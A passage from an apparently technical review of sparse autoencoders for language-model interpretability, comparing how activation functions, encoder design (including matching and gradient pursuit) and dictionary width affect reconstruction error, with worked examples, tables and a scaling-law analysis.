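This drawback makes it more surprising that cutting a weakly penalised ReLU SAE to $k$ latents sometimes gives a lower error than reaching the same L0 through a stronger penalty. Some of the advantage arises because the weaker penalty shrinks the remaining latents less. For orthonormal directions and magnitudes of 3, 1 and 0.4, a penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$ gives latents of 2.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Keeping the two largest leaves a squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.66 for training with $\lambda = 1$, which also leaves two latents active. The dictionary is perfect in both cases, so a lower error after cutting does not by itself show that the stronger penalty damages the directions.

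Weights trained under a weaker penalty could produce a code with equally few active latents and less error, so low L0 is not the source of the error. The stronger penalty must have damaged the weights during training. The refitting test showed that shrinkage explains only part of this damage, and the comparison of dictionaries under gradient pursuit suggests that worse dictionary directions explain at least some of the rest.

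## Which design leaves the least error at equal sparsity?

Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty at the same L0. The differences among these four designs are small, and their ranking varies between studies. In most studies, the design being proposed has the lowest error.

### The first comparisons

Gao and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE with 32,768 latents: ReLU with an L1 penalty, Gated, TopK, and ProLU (an earlier design with a learned threshold). At equal L0, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU and about the same error as Gated. At an L0 of 128, TopK's error also fell faster than ReLU's as the dictionary grew, so the disadvantage of L1 increases with dictionary size. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, TopK worsened the language model's predictions the least.

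Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. They trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens and covered the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. On their main measure, the increase in the language model's loss, JumpReLU consistently did better than Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. They called JumpReLU a mild improvement over existing methods. Five raters who judged 405 latents found the three designs about equally interpretable.

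Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU at L0 values of about 16, 32 and 64, training each SAE on 1 billion tokens. On GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents, BatchTopK had the lowest squared error and degraded the model's predictions least at all three L0 values. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, BatchTopK again had the lowest squared error, but JumpReLU degraded predictions less except at an L0 of about 16.

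### The size of the gap

SAEBench includes ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs trained on the same language models, which makes it possible to put numbers on these differences. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* lists reconstruction errors for many of them. It also tests a new activation function, a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients are learned in training. For a latent with pre-activation $h$, the value is

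$$z = C_{\text{out}}\,\max\!\left(0,\; r\!\left(\frac{h}{C_{\text{in}}}\right)\right), \qquad r(t) = \frac{a_0 + a_1 t + \dots + a_9 t^9}{1 + |b_1||t| + \dots + |b_8||t|^8}$$

The denominator is never less than 1, so the function stays finite. All latents share 18 coefficients and two scales, $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$. The function starts as an exact or approximate copy of the original SAE's activation function. Fine-tuning on about 20 million tokens then adjusts it together with the other weights, while a penalty keeps L0 near its original value. A control run does the same fine-tuning with the function frozen.

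The table gives the squared errors, multiplied by 100, for SAEs with 4,096 latents at layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

| Original SAE | L0 | Original error | Fine-tuned, function frozen | Fine-tuned, function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

The TopK SAE has half the error of the ReLU SAE, but it uses 31% more active latents. The learned function allows a fairer comparison, since it lowered the ReLU SAE's error by 35% at the same width and almost the same L0. In the control run, the ReLU SAE's error fell by only 2%, even though the fine-tuning had replaced the L1 penalty with one on the distance from a target L0. Removing the L1 penalty therefore seems to help little as long as the encoder keeps its ReLU, which still has to lower a latent's value to turn it off more often.

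At an L0 of about 40, the learned function removed 25% of the ReLU SAE's error. This closed about 80% of the gap to a TopK SAE with the same L0, so the full gap was about 31% of the ReLU SAE's error. If the function also closed 80% of the gap at an L0 of 122, the gap there was about 44% of the ReLU SAE's error. On that assumption, replacing L1 and ReLU with a newer design would remove 30% to 45% of the error at these sparsities.

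FVU falls by the same proportion. The TopK SAE that Stępień and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B left 14.3% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 40. If L1 raised FVU by the same proportion there as on Pythia-160M, an L1-trained SAE would leave about 21% unexplained, 6 to 7 percentage points more than the TopK SAE.

The reduction in error was smaller on a widely used ReLU SAE for GPT-2 small with an L0 of 51. There, the learned function lowered the squared error by only 3%, although it reduced the damage to predictions by 29%. The amount of error L1 adds evidently depends a good deal on the model and on how well the original SAE was trained.

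Choosing among the newer designs matters much less. In the table, JumpReLU's error is 3% higher than TopK's, but JumpReLU also has 3% fewer active latents, which could account for much of the difference. The learned function's error was about 5% lower than TopK's and about 2% lower than JumpReLU's. On Gemma 2 2B, it lowered the error of a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of about 700 from 0.468 to 0.464, a smaller change than the variation between training runs. Stępień and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK differed by at most 0.3 percentage points of FVU. All these differences correspond to less than one percentage point of FVU at the error levels they measured.

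A learned function can do better than a threshold because a pre-activation just above the threshold often comes partly from interference. Suppose a pre-activation of 1.5 comes from a feature of strength 1.5 half the time, and from interference alone the other half. A JumpReLU outputs 1.5 in both cases, for an average squared error of 1.125. An output of 0.75 would halve that error. A little shrinkage is therefore useful near the threshold. An L1 penalty shrinks weak and strong latents by the same amount, although the strong ones don't need this correction.

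### Why the rankings disagree

The training method can matter more than the activation function itself. ProLU and JumpReLU have the same kind of learned threshold, but Gao and colleagues found ProLU worse than TopK, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK. One difference is the approximate gradient that trains the threshold.

Training length may explain part of the disagreement over JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained for 8 billion tokens and checked that their SAEs had converged. Bussmann and colleagues trained for 1 billion. In the SAELens practitioner's experience, the original JumpReLU recipe needed about 2 billion, so the JumpReLU SAEs that did worse than BatchTopK may have been undertrained.

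The two groups also used different optimiser settings. Bussmann and colleagues trained all three designs with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and ordinary momentum. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used $7\times10^{-5}$ and no momentum, after finding that lower momentum slightly improved JumpReLU's frontier. Training every design with the same settings favours whichever design those settings suit best.

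Small differences in L0 can also change how the designs rank. In the TopK results of Stępień and colleagues, doubling L0 from 40 to 80 lowered the error by about 17%. At that rate, a 5% difference in L0 changes the error by a little over 1%, which is as large as many reported differences between designs. Bussmann and colleagues criticised the JumpReLU evaluation for comparing SAEs with quite different L0 values. The criticism applies mainly to the interpretability ratings, for which Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. Their frontiers join SAEs at several sparsities, so readers can compare the designs at equal L0.

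The ranking can also depend on how error is measured. On Gemma 2 2B at L0 values of 32 and 64, BatchTopK has the lowest squared error, but JumpReLU does the least damage to the model's predictions.

Dead latents also increase a design's error, but the effect varies. In the control run for the JumpReLU SAE in the table, fine-tuning raised the share of live latents from 81% to almost 100%, but the error fell by less than 1%. The revived latents trained on only about 20 million tokens, so this result may understate how much they can reduce the error.

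### Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens

L0 counts all active latents equally, however often they fire, so comparing designs at equal L0 doesn't account for differences in firing frequency. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs had about as many of these latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer. In very sparse SAEs of either design, these latents almost disappeared.

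Gated SAEs still have some frequent latents. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 70, the Gated ones had an extra group of latents that fired on between 1% and 10% of tokens. When latents were counted as frequent if they fired on more than 1% of tokens, instead of 10%, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0.

The sparsity penalties may explain this pattern. Suppose one latent has a value of 5 on half of all tokens, and another has a value of 0.5 equally often. An L1 penalty is ten times as large for the first latent as for the second. An L0 penalty is the same for both, and in a TopK SAE each takes up one of the K places whenever it fires. Gated SAEs, which apply an L1 penalty to the gate, therefore discourage strong, frequent latents more than JumpReLU and TopK SAEs do.

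JumpReLU's advantage over Gated is harder to interpret because a design can lower its error by giving permanently active latents to any directions that are active on most tokens, without reconstructing the rest of the activation any better. A fairer test would limit frequently active latents equally in both designs before comparing their errors.

### One sparse-coding problem behind three designs

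The small differences between JumpReLU and TopK make more sense if both are approximate solutions to nearly the same problem. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, start from the problem of finding the best sparse code for a single activation with a fixed dictionary $D$ and bias $b$:

$$\min_z\; \tfrac12\|x - (Dz + b)\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

where $R$ is a penalty that favours sparse codes. A standard way to solve this is the proximal gradient method, which alternates between two steps. The first is a gradient step that lowers the reconstruction error. The second applies the proximal operator of the penalty,

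$$\text{prox}_{\lambda R}(u) = \arg\min_v\; \tfrac12\|v - u\|_2^2 + \lambda R(v)$$

which replaces a code $u$ with the code that best balances closeness to $u$ against a low penalty.

A gradient step of size 1 from a code of zeros gives $u = D^\top(x - b)$, the projection of the centred activation onto each dictionary direction. The proximal operator then turns these projections into a sparse code. An SAE encoder also applies a linear map followed by a sparsifying function, but it learns its own matrix and bias.

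Zhu and colleagues show which penalties lead to which activation functions when the latents cannot be negative:

- The L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from each projection and sets negative results to zero. This is a ReLU with a lowered bias.
- A penalty on the number of nonzero latents leads to a JumpReLU with threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.
- A limit of $k$ nonzero latents, with no other penalty, leads to TopK.

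The cutoffs differ from the $\lambda/2$ and $\sqrt{\lambda}$ derived earlier only because the squared error here carries a factor of ½.

Zhu and colleagues think this explains why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU, since both functions are derived from counting active latents rather than summing their magnitudes. The explanation gives no reason to prefer JumpReLU to TopK. JumpReLU corresponds to a penalty for each active latent, and TopK to a limit on how many can be active. Similarly, BatchTopK corresponds to a limit on the total number of active latents across a batch.

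A single step solves the problem exactly only if the dictionary directions are orthonormal. In the earlier example of two overlapping directions, a JumpReLU with a threshold below 1.2 would also keep the unneeded second latent. Training can adjust the encoder to reduce such errors, but all three designs still produce their codes in one step.

### Latents that can be negative

With all three penalties, latents must also be non-negative. An SAE with this constraint needs two latents with opposite decoder directions to represent a feature that can point either way along an axis. Zhu and colleagues remove the constraint in AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. For an activation with components 3, −2 and 1 along three orthonormal directions and $k = 2$, TopK keeps 3 and 1, with a squared error of 4, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2,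 with a squared error of 1.

TopK could match this by adding a fourth latent for the reverse of the second direction. Any AbsTopK SAE with $n$ latents computes the same reconstructions as a TopK SAE with $2n$ latents, in which each latent has a twin with its encoder row, bias and decoder column negated. Signed latents therefore save parameters, but they cannot reach a lower error than the best TopK SAE of twice the width. According to the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs, doubling a dictionary of 16,384 latents at $k = 32$ lowers the error by about 6%. If AbsTopK improved on TopK by that much, the gain would look like the removal of a training artifact if width means the number of latents, but like the effect of a larger dictionary if width means the number of available directions.

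Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. Its comparison with TopK is more informative than its comparison with JumpReLU, because they varied JumpReLU's sparsity by setting its threshold by hand instead of learning it.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) modifies the Gated SAE so that latents can be negative as well as positive. Each latent's gate has two thresholds. The latent is positive above the upper threshold, negative below the lower one, and off in between. A separate magnitude path supplies the value, as in the original Gated SAE. Wieciech and colleagues compared sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents to ordinary Gated SAEs of the same width and of twice the width, at a middle layer of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B.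 The table shows the difference in variance explained at an L0 of 64, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the sign-aware SAE explained more variance.

| Activations | Against Gated, same width | Against Gated, twice the width |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +1.3 | +2.2 |
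| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The sign-aware SAE reconstructs MLP outputs better than the Gated SAE, attention outputs slightly worse, and the residual stream almost equally well. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, it explained about 72% of the variance, 1.7 percentage points more than a Gated SAE of the same width, which reduced the unexplained variance by about 6%.

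The sign-aware SAE's modest advantage on SmolLM3-3B's MLP output may be due more to its larger number of live latents than to the signs. It had almost no dead latents, while about 82% were dead in the wider Gated SAE and about 52% in the narrower one. The wider Gated SAE therefore had only about 5,900 live latents, against 7,900 in the narrower one, and explained 0.9 points less variance. Better-trained Gated SAEs might close the gap, particularly as each SAE in this comparison was trained on only about 58 million activations. On attention outputs, however, the sign-aware SAE did slightly worse despite also having far fewer dead latents.

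It is also unclear how often a single latent captures a meaningful opposition, such as "too high" against "too low". In the half-width sign-aware SAE for SmolLM3-3B's MLP output, 77% of latents fired often enough on both sides for Wieciech and colleagues to measure each side separately. But judges who did not know which design they were looking at could rarely name an opposition between the sides of two-sided latents, or between nearly opposite pairs of latents in ordinary Gated SAEs. Many signed latents may simply combine two patterns that seldom occur together.

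### A search by coding agents

An automated search could show whether human designers have missed an easy improvement. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, built a system in which coding agents propose a change, run an experiment and pass on what they learned. One of its five test tasks was to improve an SAE's reconstruction at fixed sparsity without harming the language model's behaviour or leaving latents unused. The agents started from a TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and a program based on SAEBench scored their attempts. Each search had 20 rounds, and each attempt could use two H100 GPUs for up to an hour.

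The main results do not establish a verified gain over TopK. Lange and colleagues report that the best scores rose during the searches, but a best score so far can never fall. They also report an AI reviewer's ratings of the resulting manuscripts, which they treat as a proxy for quality and not as evidence that the science is correct. Neither result measures SAE error at equal L0. The discoveries they highlight concern other subjects, including a method for adapting language models and an optimisation algorithm.

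Confirming a gain would require retraining the winning SAE with several random seeds and comparing it with well-tuned JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same width, L0 and number of training tokens. The comparison should use activations that were not used in the search. Otherwise, the agents could improve the score by tuning learning rates for short training runs, and the advantage might disappear once the baselines had trained to convergence.

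### What the smaller gains imply

Replacing L1 and ReLU reduced error at the same width and L0, so the error it removed was a training artifact. On Pythia-160M, that was a large share of the residual error. Later changes to the activation function have removed much less, which suggests that little of a modern SAE's error depends on the choice between Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. The exception is at high L0, where the learned function in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* removed 13% of the error of a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. That SAE had an L0 of 640, close to the 768 dimensions of the activation, and already had very little error.

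These SAEs each compute their pre-activations with a single linear map and learn by gradient descent on squared error. A weakness in any of these shared parts would raise the error of every design, so comparing the designs would not reveal it. Small differences among designs therefore do not mean that the remaining error is due to a limited budget or to the activations themselves. Gao and colleagues found one shared weakness in their refitting test, where TopK encoders had not produced the best values even for the latents they had selected.

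## How much of the error comes from a weak encoder?

In every design compared so far, the encoder computes each pre-activation from the activation alone, without accounting for other latents that explain the same part of it. The encoder gap is the extra error this causes compared with the best sparse code in the same dictionary. It is also called the amortisation gap because the encoder learns one fast function for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

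### Why one pass is not enough

Suppose again that two unit directions have a cosine of 0.6, say $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and that the encoder rows match the decoder columns. The second latent has a pre-activation of 1 on the activation $d_2$, but an unwanted pre-activation of 1.2 on the activation $2d_1$. Any threshold low enough for the second latent to fire on $d_2$ therefore also lets it fire on $2d_1$, where it should be off.

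With only two directions, a different encoder row solves the problem. The row $(0, 1.25)$ gives the second latent the correct pre-activations, 0 on $2d_1$ and 1 on $d_2$. But if the dictionary also contains $d_3 = (0, 1)$, this row responds to $d_3$ with 1.25, where the original row responded with 0.8, so removing the interference from $d_1$ has increased the interference from $d_3$. In a plane, no nonzero row is orthogonal to both $d_1$ and $d_3$.

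*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this problem is general. The argument is easiest to follow for non-negative features. Suppose there are $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, with $N > M$, and any two features can occur together. Latent $i$ must output the strength of feature $i$ whether or not feature $j$ is also present, so feature $j$ must add nothing to latent $i$'s pre-activation. If this holds for every pair, multiplying the encoder matrix by the matrix of feature directions gives the $N \times N$ identity matrix, which has rank $N$. But the product passes through only $M$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $M$, which is a contradiction.

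The proof uses a ReLU, but the same argument applies to JumpReLU and TopK because they also leave the pre-activations of active latents unchanged. The argument does not apply if only one feature occurs at a time, as with the two rare features that a ReLU can recover from a single number.

A search for the active features can recover them in cases where a single encoder pass cannot. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the features, can do this with a number of dimensions proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. For 60 active features out of 16,384, ignoring constants, that is about 3,600 dimensions for the linear map and about 340 for the search.

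The theorem shows that a gap exists but not how large it is, because it requires exact recovery of every possible combination of features. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier results in which a ReLU encoder that starts close to the true dictionary recovers most randomly drawn codes. If the difficult combinations are rare in a language model, the encoder could add little error on average.

### Searching for the code

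To measure the gap, researchers keep a trained decoder, discard the encoder and search for a good code for each activation separately. This is called inference-time optimisation. Finding the best code is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, so they use approximations. Lewis Smith described several in 2024, in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. The simplest is matching pursuit:

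1. Start with the whole activation, minus the decoder bias, as the residual.
2. Project the residual onto every dictionary direction and choose the direction with the largest projection.
3. Give that latent the projection as its value and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until the code has the desired number of latents.

Matching pursuit subtracts each chosen latent's contribution before choosing the next, which removes that latent's interference. Suppose the activation is $2d_1 + 0.5e$, where $e$ is orthogonal to both $d_1$ and $d_2$, and two latents are allowed. The projections onto $d_1$, $d_2$ and $e$ are 2, 1.2 and 0.5, so a TopK encoder with matching rows chooses $d_1$ and $d_2$, leaving a squared error of 1.69. Refitting the two values sets the coefficient of $d_2$ to zero and lowers the error to 0.25, but the reconstruction still lacks $e$. Matching pursuit subtracts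 $2d_1$ first, which leaves $0.5e$, so it chooses $e$ next and the error is zero.

Matching pursuit never changes a value once it has set it. On the activation $2d_1 + d_2 + 0.5e$, the first projection is 2.6, because $d_2$ also contributes to it. Subtracting $2.6\,d_1$ then leaves too little for $d_2$. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by recomputing the best values for all the chosen latents after every choice. The exact computation requires matrix operations that run slowly on machine learning chips.

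Gradient pursuit, which Smith used, replaces this exact calculation with one gradient step each time it chooses a direction. The projections of the residual onto the chosen directions already give the gradient, up to a constant factor, so the step needs little extra computation. A simple formula gives the step size that lowers the error most, and the algorithm then sets any negative values to zero. In the example, the third step adds $e$ and lowers the value for $d_1$ from 2.6 to 2.22.

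| Method, with three latents | Values for $d_1$, $d_2$, $e$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with matching rows | 2.6, 2.2, 0.5 | 2.66 |
| Matching pursuit | 2.6, 0.64, 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Gradient pursuit | 2.22, 0.64, 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0 |

A trained encoder would do better than the first row, because training can adjust its weights and biases. The pursuit methods are also imperfect, because they choose directions greedily and may start with one that lies between two correct ones. Their improvement over an encoder is therefore a lower bound on the encoder gap.

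### Gains in a fixed dictionary

Smith applied gradient pursuit to dictionaries from L1-trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. At a given L0, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the model's loss than the original encoders did, and he reports similar results at other sites and in larger models. It performed very poorly with randomly chosen directions, so the gain depended on a good dictionary.

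Some of this gain must come from undoing shrinkage, which affects L1-trained encoders but not gradient pursuit. The choice of latents also mattered. The Google DeepMind researchers found that gradient pursuit consistently did better than both refitting the values of the encoder's own top latents and applying a learned correction for shrinkage.

In one SAE with an L0 of around 40, Smith compared the values that the encoder and the search gave an interpretable latent. The values agreed closely when the latent was strongly active, but were barely correlated when it was weakly active. Interference should matter most for weak activations, since overlap alone can easily produce a small pre-activation. Smith also warned that the many tiny activations of L1-trained encoders exaggerate the search's advantage at equal L0.

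Engels and colleagues provide a better test for modern SAEs. They applied gradient pursuit to JumpReLU SAEs from the original Gemma Scope collection, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60. For each token, gradient pursuit used the same number of latents as the encoder. It lowered the total FVU "by 3 to 5%". The nonlinear part of the error, which no linear map of the activation can predict, hardly changed.

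The paper's text does not specify whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points. If an SAE left 25% of the variance unexplained, a relative reduction of 3% to 5% would lower that figure by about one percentage point, while a reduction of 3 to 5 percentage points would remove 12% to 20% of the error. The relative reading seems more likely, because Engels and colleagues write "an absolute 5 percent" elsewhere when they mean percentage points. On that reading, the gain is far smaller than the 30% to 45% estimated earlier for replacing L1 and ReLU.

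Engels and colleagues count only the reduction in nonlinear error as encoder error, so it appears as a very small part of the residual in their breakdown. The definition used here assigns the whole reduction in FVU to the encoder gap, because the dictionary and L0 stayed the same.

They suggest that the search mainly fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but this is weak evidence of shrinkage. By the norm identity, a reconstruction that missed 19% of the squared length would be just as short without any shrinkage. Interference is another possible explanation. When $d_1$ wrongly activates the latent for $d_2$, the resulting error is proportional to the strength of $d_1$, so a linear map could predict much of it.

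O'Neill and colleagues tested the encoder on synthetic data, where they knew the true dictionary and codes. Each activation combined 3 of 16 features in 8 dimensions. They fixed the decoder to the true dictionary and scored each method by the correlation between its latents and the true features. An encoder with a hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary SAE encoder, and inference-time optimisation scored highest. The true feature values came from a normal distribution, so they could be negative. Inference-time optimisation, as described, could output negative values, which a ReLU encoder cannot do, and this may account for part of its lead.

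When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, the MLP encoders again did better. Their advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. An encoder may therefore lose more when the number of features is more realistic, but these scores measure how well the latents match the features and cannot be converted into FVU.

### Gains when the dictionary is trained with the encoder

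A search in a fixed dictionary may understate what a better encoder could achieve, because the dictionary was trained with a linear encoder. Heavily overlapping directions are hard to tell apart in one pass, so training tends to avoid them even where they would fit the activations better. With an encoder that can tell them apart, training can use those directions.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built MP-SAE, an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder and trains the dictionary through all the steps of the search. It uses the same directions to encode and decode, so it has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE of the same width. It takes more computation, because each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary. Without shortcuts, finding a code with 60 latents takes about as much computation as 60 ordinary encoder passes.

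Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAEs with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 latents, the MP-SAE reconstructed the images best across sparsity levels. With 10 active latents, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other designs levelled off. A plateau in an ordinary SAE can therefore come from its encoder, though the pixels of handwritten digits are very different from a language model's activations.

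The companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), trained SAEs on four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), with dictionaries 25 times as wide as the activations. MP-SAEs explained more variance than the other designs at comparable sparsity on all four models. The paper plots these results as curves from one training run per setting, so the size of the gain can't be estimated precisely.

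The paper also measured the overlap between dictionary directions, defined as the largest sum of absolute cosines between one direction and a group of others. As expected, MP-SAEs had more overlap than ordinary SAEs across the whole dictionary, but less among the latents active on the same input. The overlap is lower among these latents because each encoding step removes the activation's component along the chosen direction.

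*From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that MP-SAEs may capture some of the dark matter that linear encoders miss, and cites their lower reconstruction error as indirect evidence. An MP-SAE selects latents one at a time, and each selection changes the residual, so the later latents depend nonlinearly on the activation. The result from Engels and colleagues suggests that a better search alone would not remove much nonlinear error. But they kept dictionaries trained with linear encoders, so their result does not rule out that MP-SAEs capture some of the dark matter.

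For language models, the best figures come from three SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents and an L1 penalty. One had an ordinary encoder, one had an MLP encoder, and the third used a locally competitive algorithm, which searched for each code with 100 gradient steps.

| Encoder | Normalised MSE | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% |
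| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% |
| Iterative search | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none |

The MLP encoder had 10% less error with 13% fewer active latents, so its advantage at equal L0 would be somewhat larger than 10%. It had this advantage even with twice as many dead latents. But it also had about 11 times as many weights, and O'Neill and colleagues did not compare it with a TopK or JumpReLU SAE. An MLP might partly make up for weaknesses of L1 training that those designs avoid with less compute.

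The iterative search had the highest error but used about half as many latents as the ordinary encoder. Judging by how error changes with L0 in other SAEs, the two probably have a similar trade-off between error and sparsity. The search's L0 also depends partly on the choice of cutoff, because none of its values were exactly zero and O'Neill and colleagues ignored those below $10^{-5}$. They say they had not optimised this method for the scale of the experiment, so its result is weak evidence that searching fails to help.

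### Could the model read the same code?

According to Smith, Anthropic's early work on SAEs deliberately avoided stronger encoders. A language model probably does not run an iterative search to read its own activations, so a stronger encoder might find a code that reconstructs them well from features the model never uses. On this view, a linear encoder's weakness is useful because it limits the SAE to features that the next layer could plausibly read.

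Smith considered this an important concern, but thought it applied much less to inference-time optimisation with a dictionary learned by an ordinary SAE, because the directions are then ones that a linear encoder found useful and only their values on each input change. He inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability between the two methods, but he did not recommend replacing encoders with inference-time optimisation without a more detailed study.

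O'Neill and colleagues reply that a single linear step is too strict a limit, because many attention and MLP layers produce the activations and later layers can also process them over several steps. They also tested whether stronger encoders produce unintelligible latents. GPT-4o described 500 latents per method, and a second copy used each description to predict where the latent would fire. The median score was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for both the ordinary encoder and the iterative search.

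That result is evidence against the worry that stronger encoders necessarily produce uninterpretable latents. It does not settle Anthropic's objection, because a model might not use a feature even if a person or another model can describe it. The descriptions were also based on each latent's ten strongest activations, whereas Smith found that a different encoding method mainly changes the weak ones.

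*SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives the objection some experimental support. It tests SAEs trained at an L0 of 25 on synthetic activations with known features, varying the number of dimensions to change how much the features overlap. As overlap increased, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance and other designs explained less, but the MP-SAEs' latents matched the true features less well. The paper concludes that MP-SAEs exploit the overlap to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

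In synthetic tests by O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, training with a search produced latents that matched the true features over 10% better than an SAE's did, but lowered the error at each L0 only slightly. Their search minimised an L1 loss, whereas an MP-SAE chooses its latents greedily, and their data contained far fewer features. Whether a stronger encoder finds the right features may therefore depend on the kind of search and the number of features in the data.

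Replacing the language model's activations with their reconstruction partly tests whether the model uses what the search recovers. Smith's search improved the model's predictions as well as the reconstruction, so the encoder had been losing information that the model uses. But later layers receive only the reconstructed sum, which many different codes can produce, so better predictions don't show that the model uses the particular latents the search selected.

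## How much error remains as the autoencoder grows?

Widening a dictionary at a fixed L0 should gradually remove the error that comes from missing directions. If the error levels off above zero, the remaining error must have another cause. At an L0 of 60, a formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs for GPT-4 levels off at an error of about 19% of the variance, and one that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B levels off at almost the same value. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the models, layers, data and preprocessing all differed. Both values are also extrapolations to dictionaries far wider than those used in the fits.

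### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They fitted the error at convergence as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The error $L$ is the MSE divided by the MSE of always predicting the mean, so it is the FVU of activations rescaled to the same length.

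For any fixed $k$, the formula reduces to a power law in the width plus a constant. With $k = 32$ it becomes

$$L \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

The first term is the error that a wider dictionary would remove, and the constant is the floor.

| $k$ | Exponent of $n$ | Error with 131,072 latents | Error with 16.8 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.163 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
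| 128 | −0.221 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 512 | −0.279 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

At $k = 32$, doubling the width removes only about 11% of the first term. To get within 0.01 of the floor, an SAE would need more than 20 trillion latents, over a million times as many as the largest one in the study. At realistic widths, much of the error above the floor is therefore still budget error.

The floor falls as $k$ rises, so it is not a fixed property of the activations. Noise could still be the cause, because more active latents can absorb more of it, so a fixed amount of noise would also leave a lower floor at a higher $k$. But the figure of 0.20 depends on both GPT-4's activations and the limit of 32 active latents, so it cannot be used to estimate how noisy the activations are.

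The formula applies only when $k$ is far below the dimension of the activations. It gives a floor of 0.12 even at $k = 10{,}000$, although reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension. On GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the trends already bend at $k = 512$. The coefficients are also specific to one model. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs for larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly with width.

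### What the constant could be

An infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct any activation, so Gao and colleagues at first expected the fit to need no constant term. They added one because it substantially improved the fit. They tentatively suggest that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, with pure noise as the unstructured extreme, and that the error on less structured components falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

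To test how SAEs handle noise, researchers trained them on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, at $k = 32$. As the SAEs grew, the error fell with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension.

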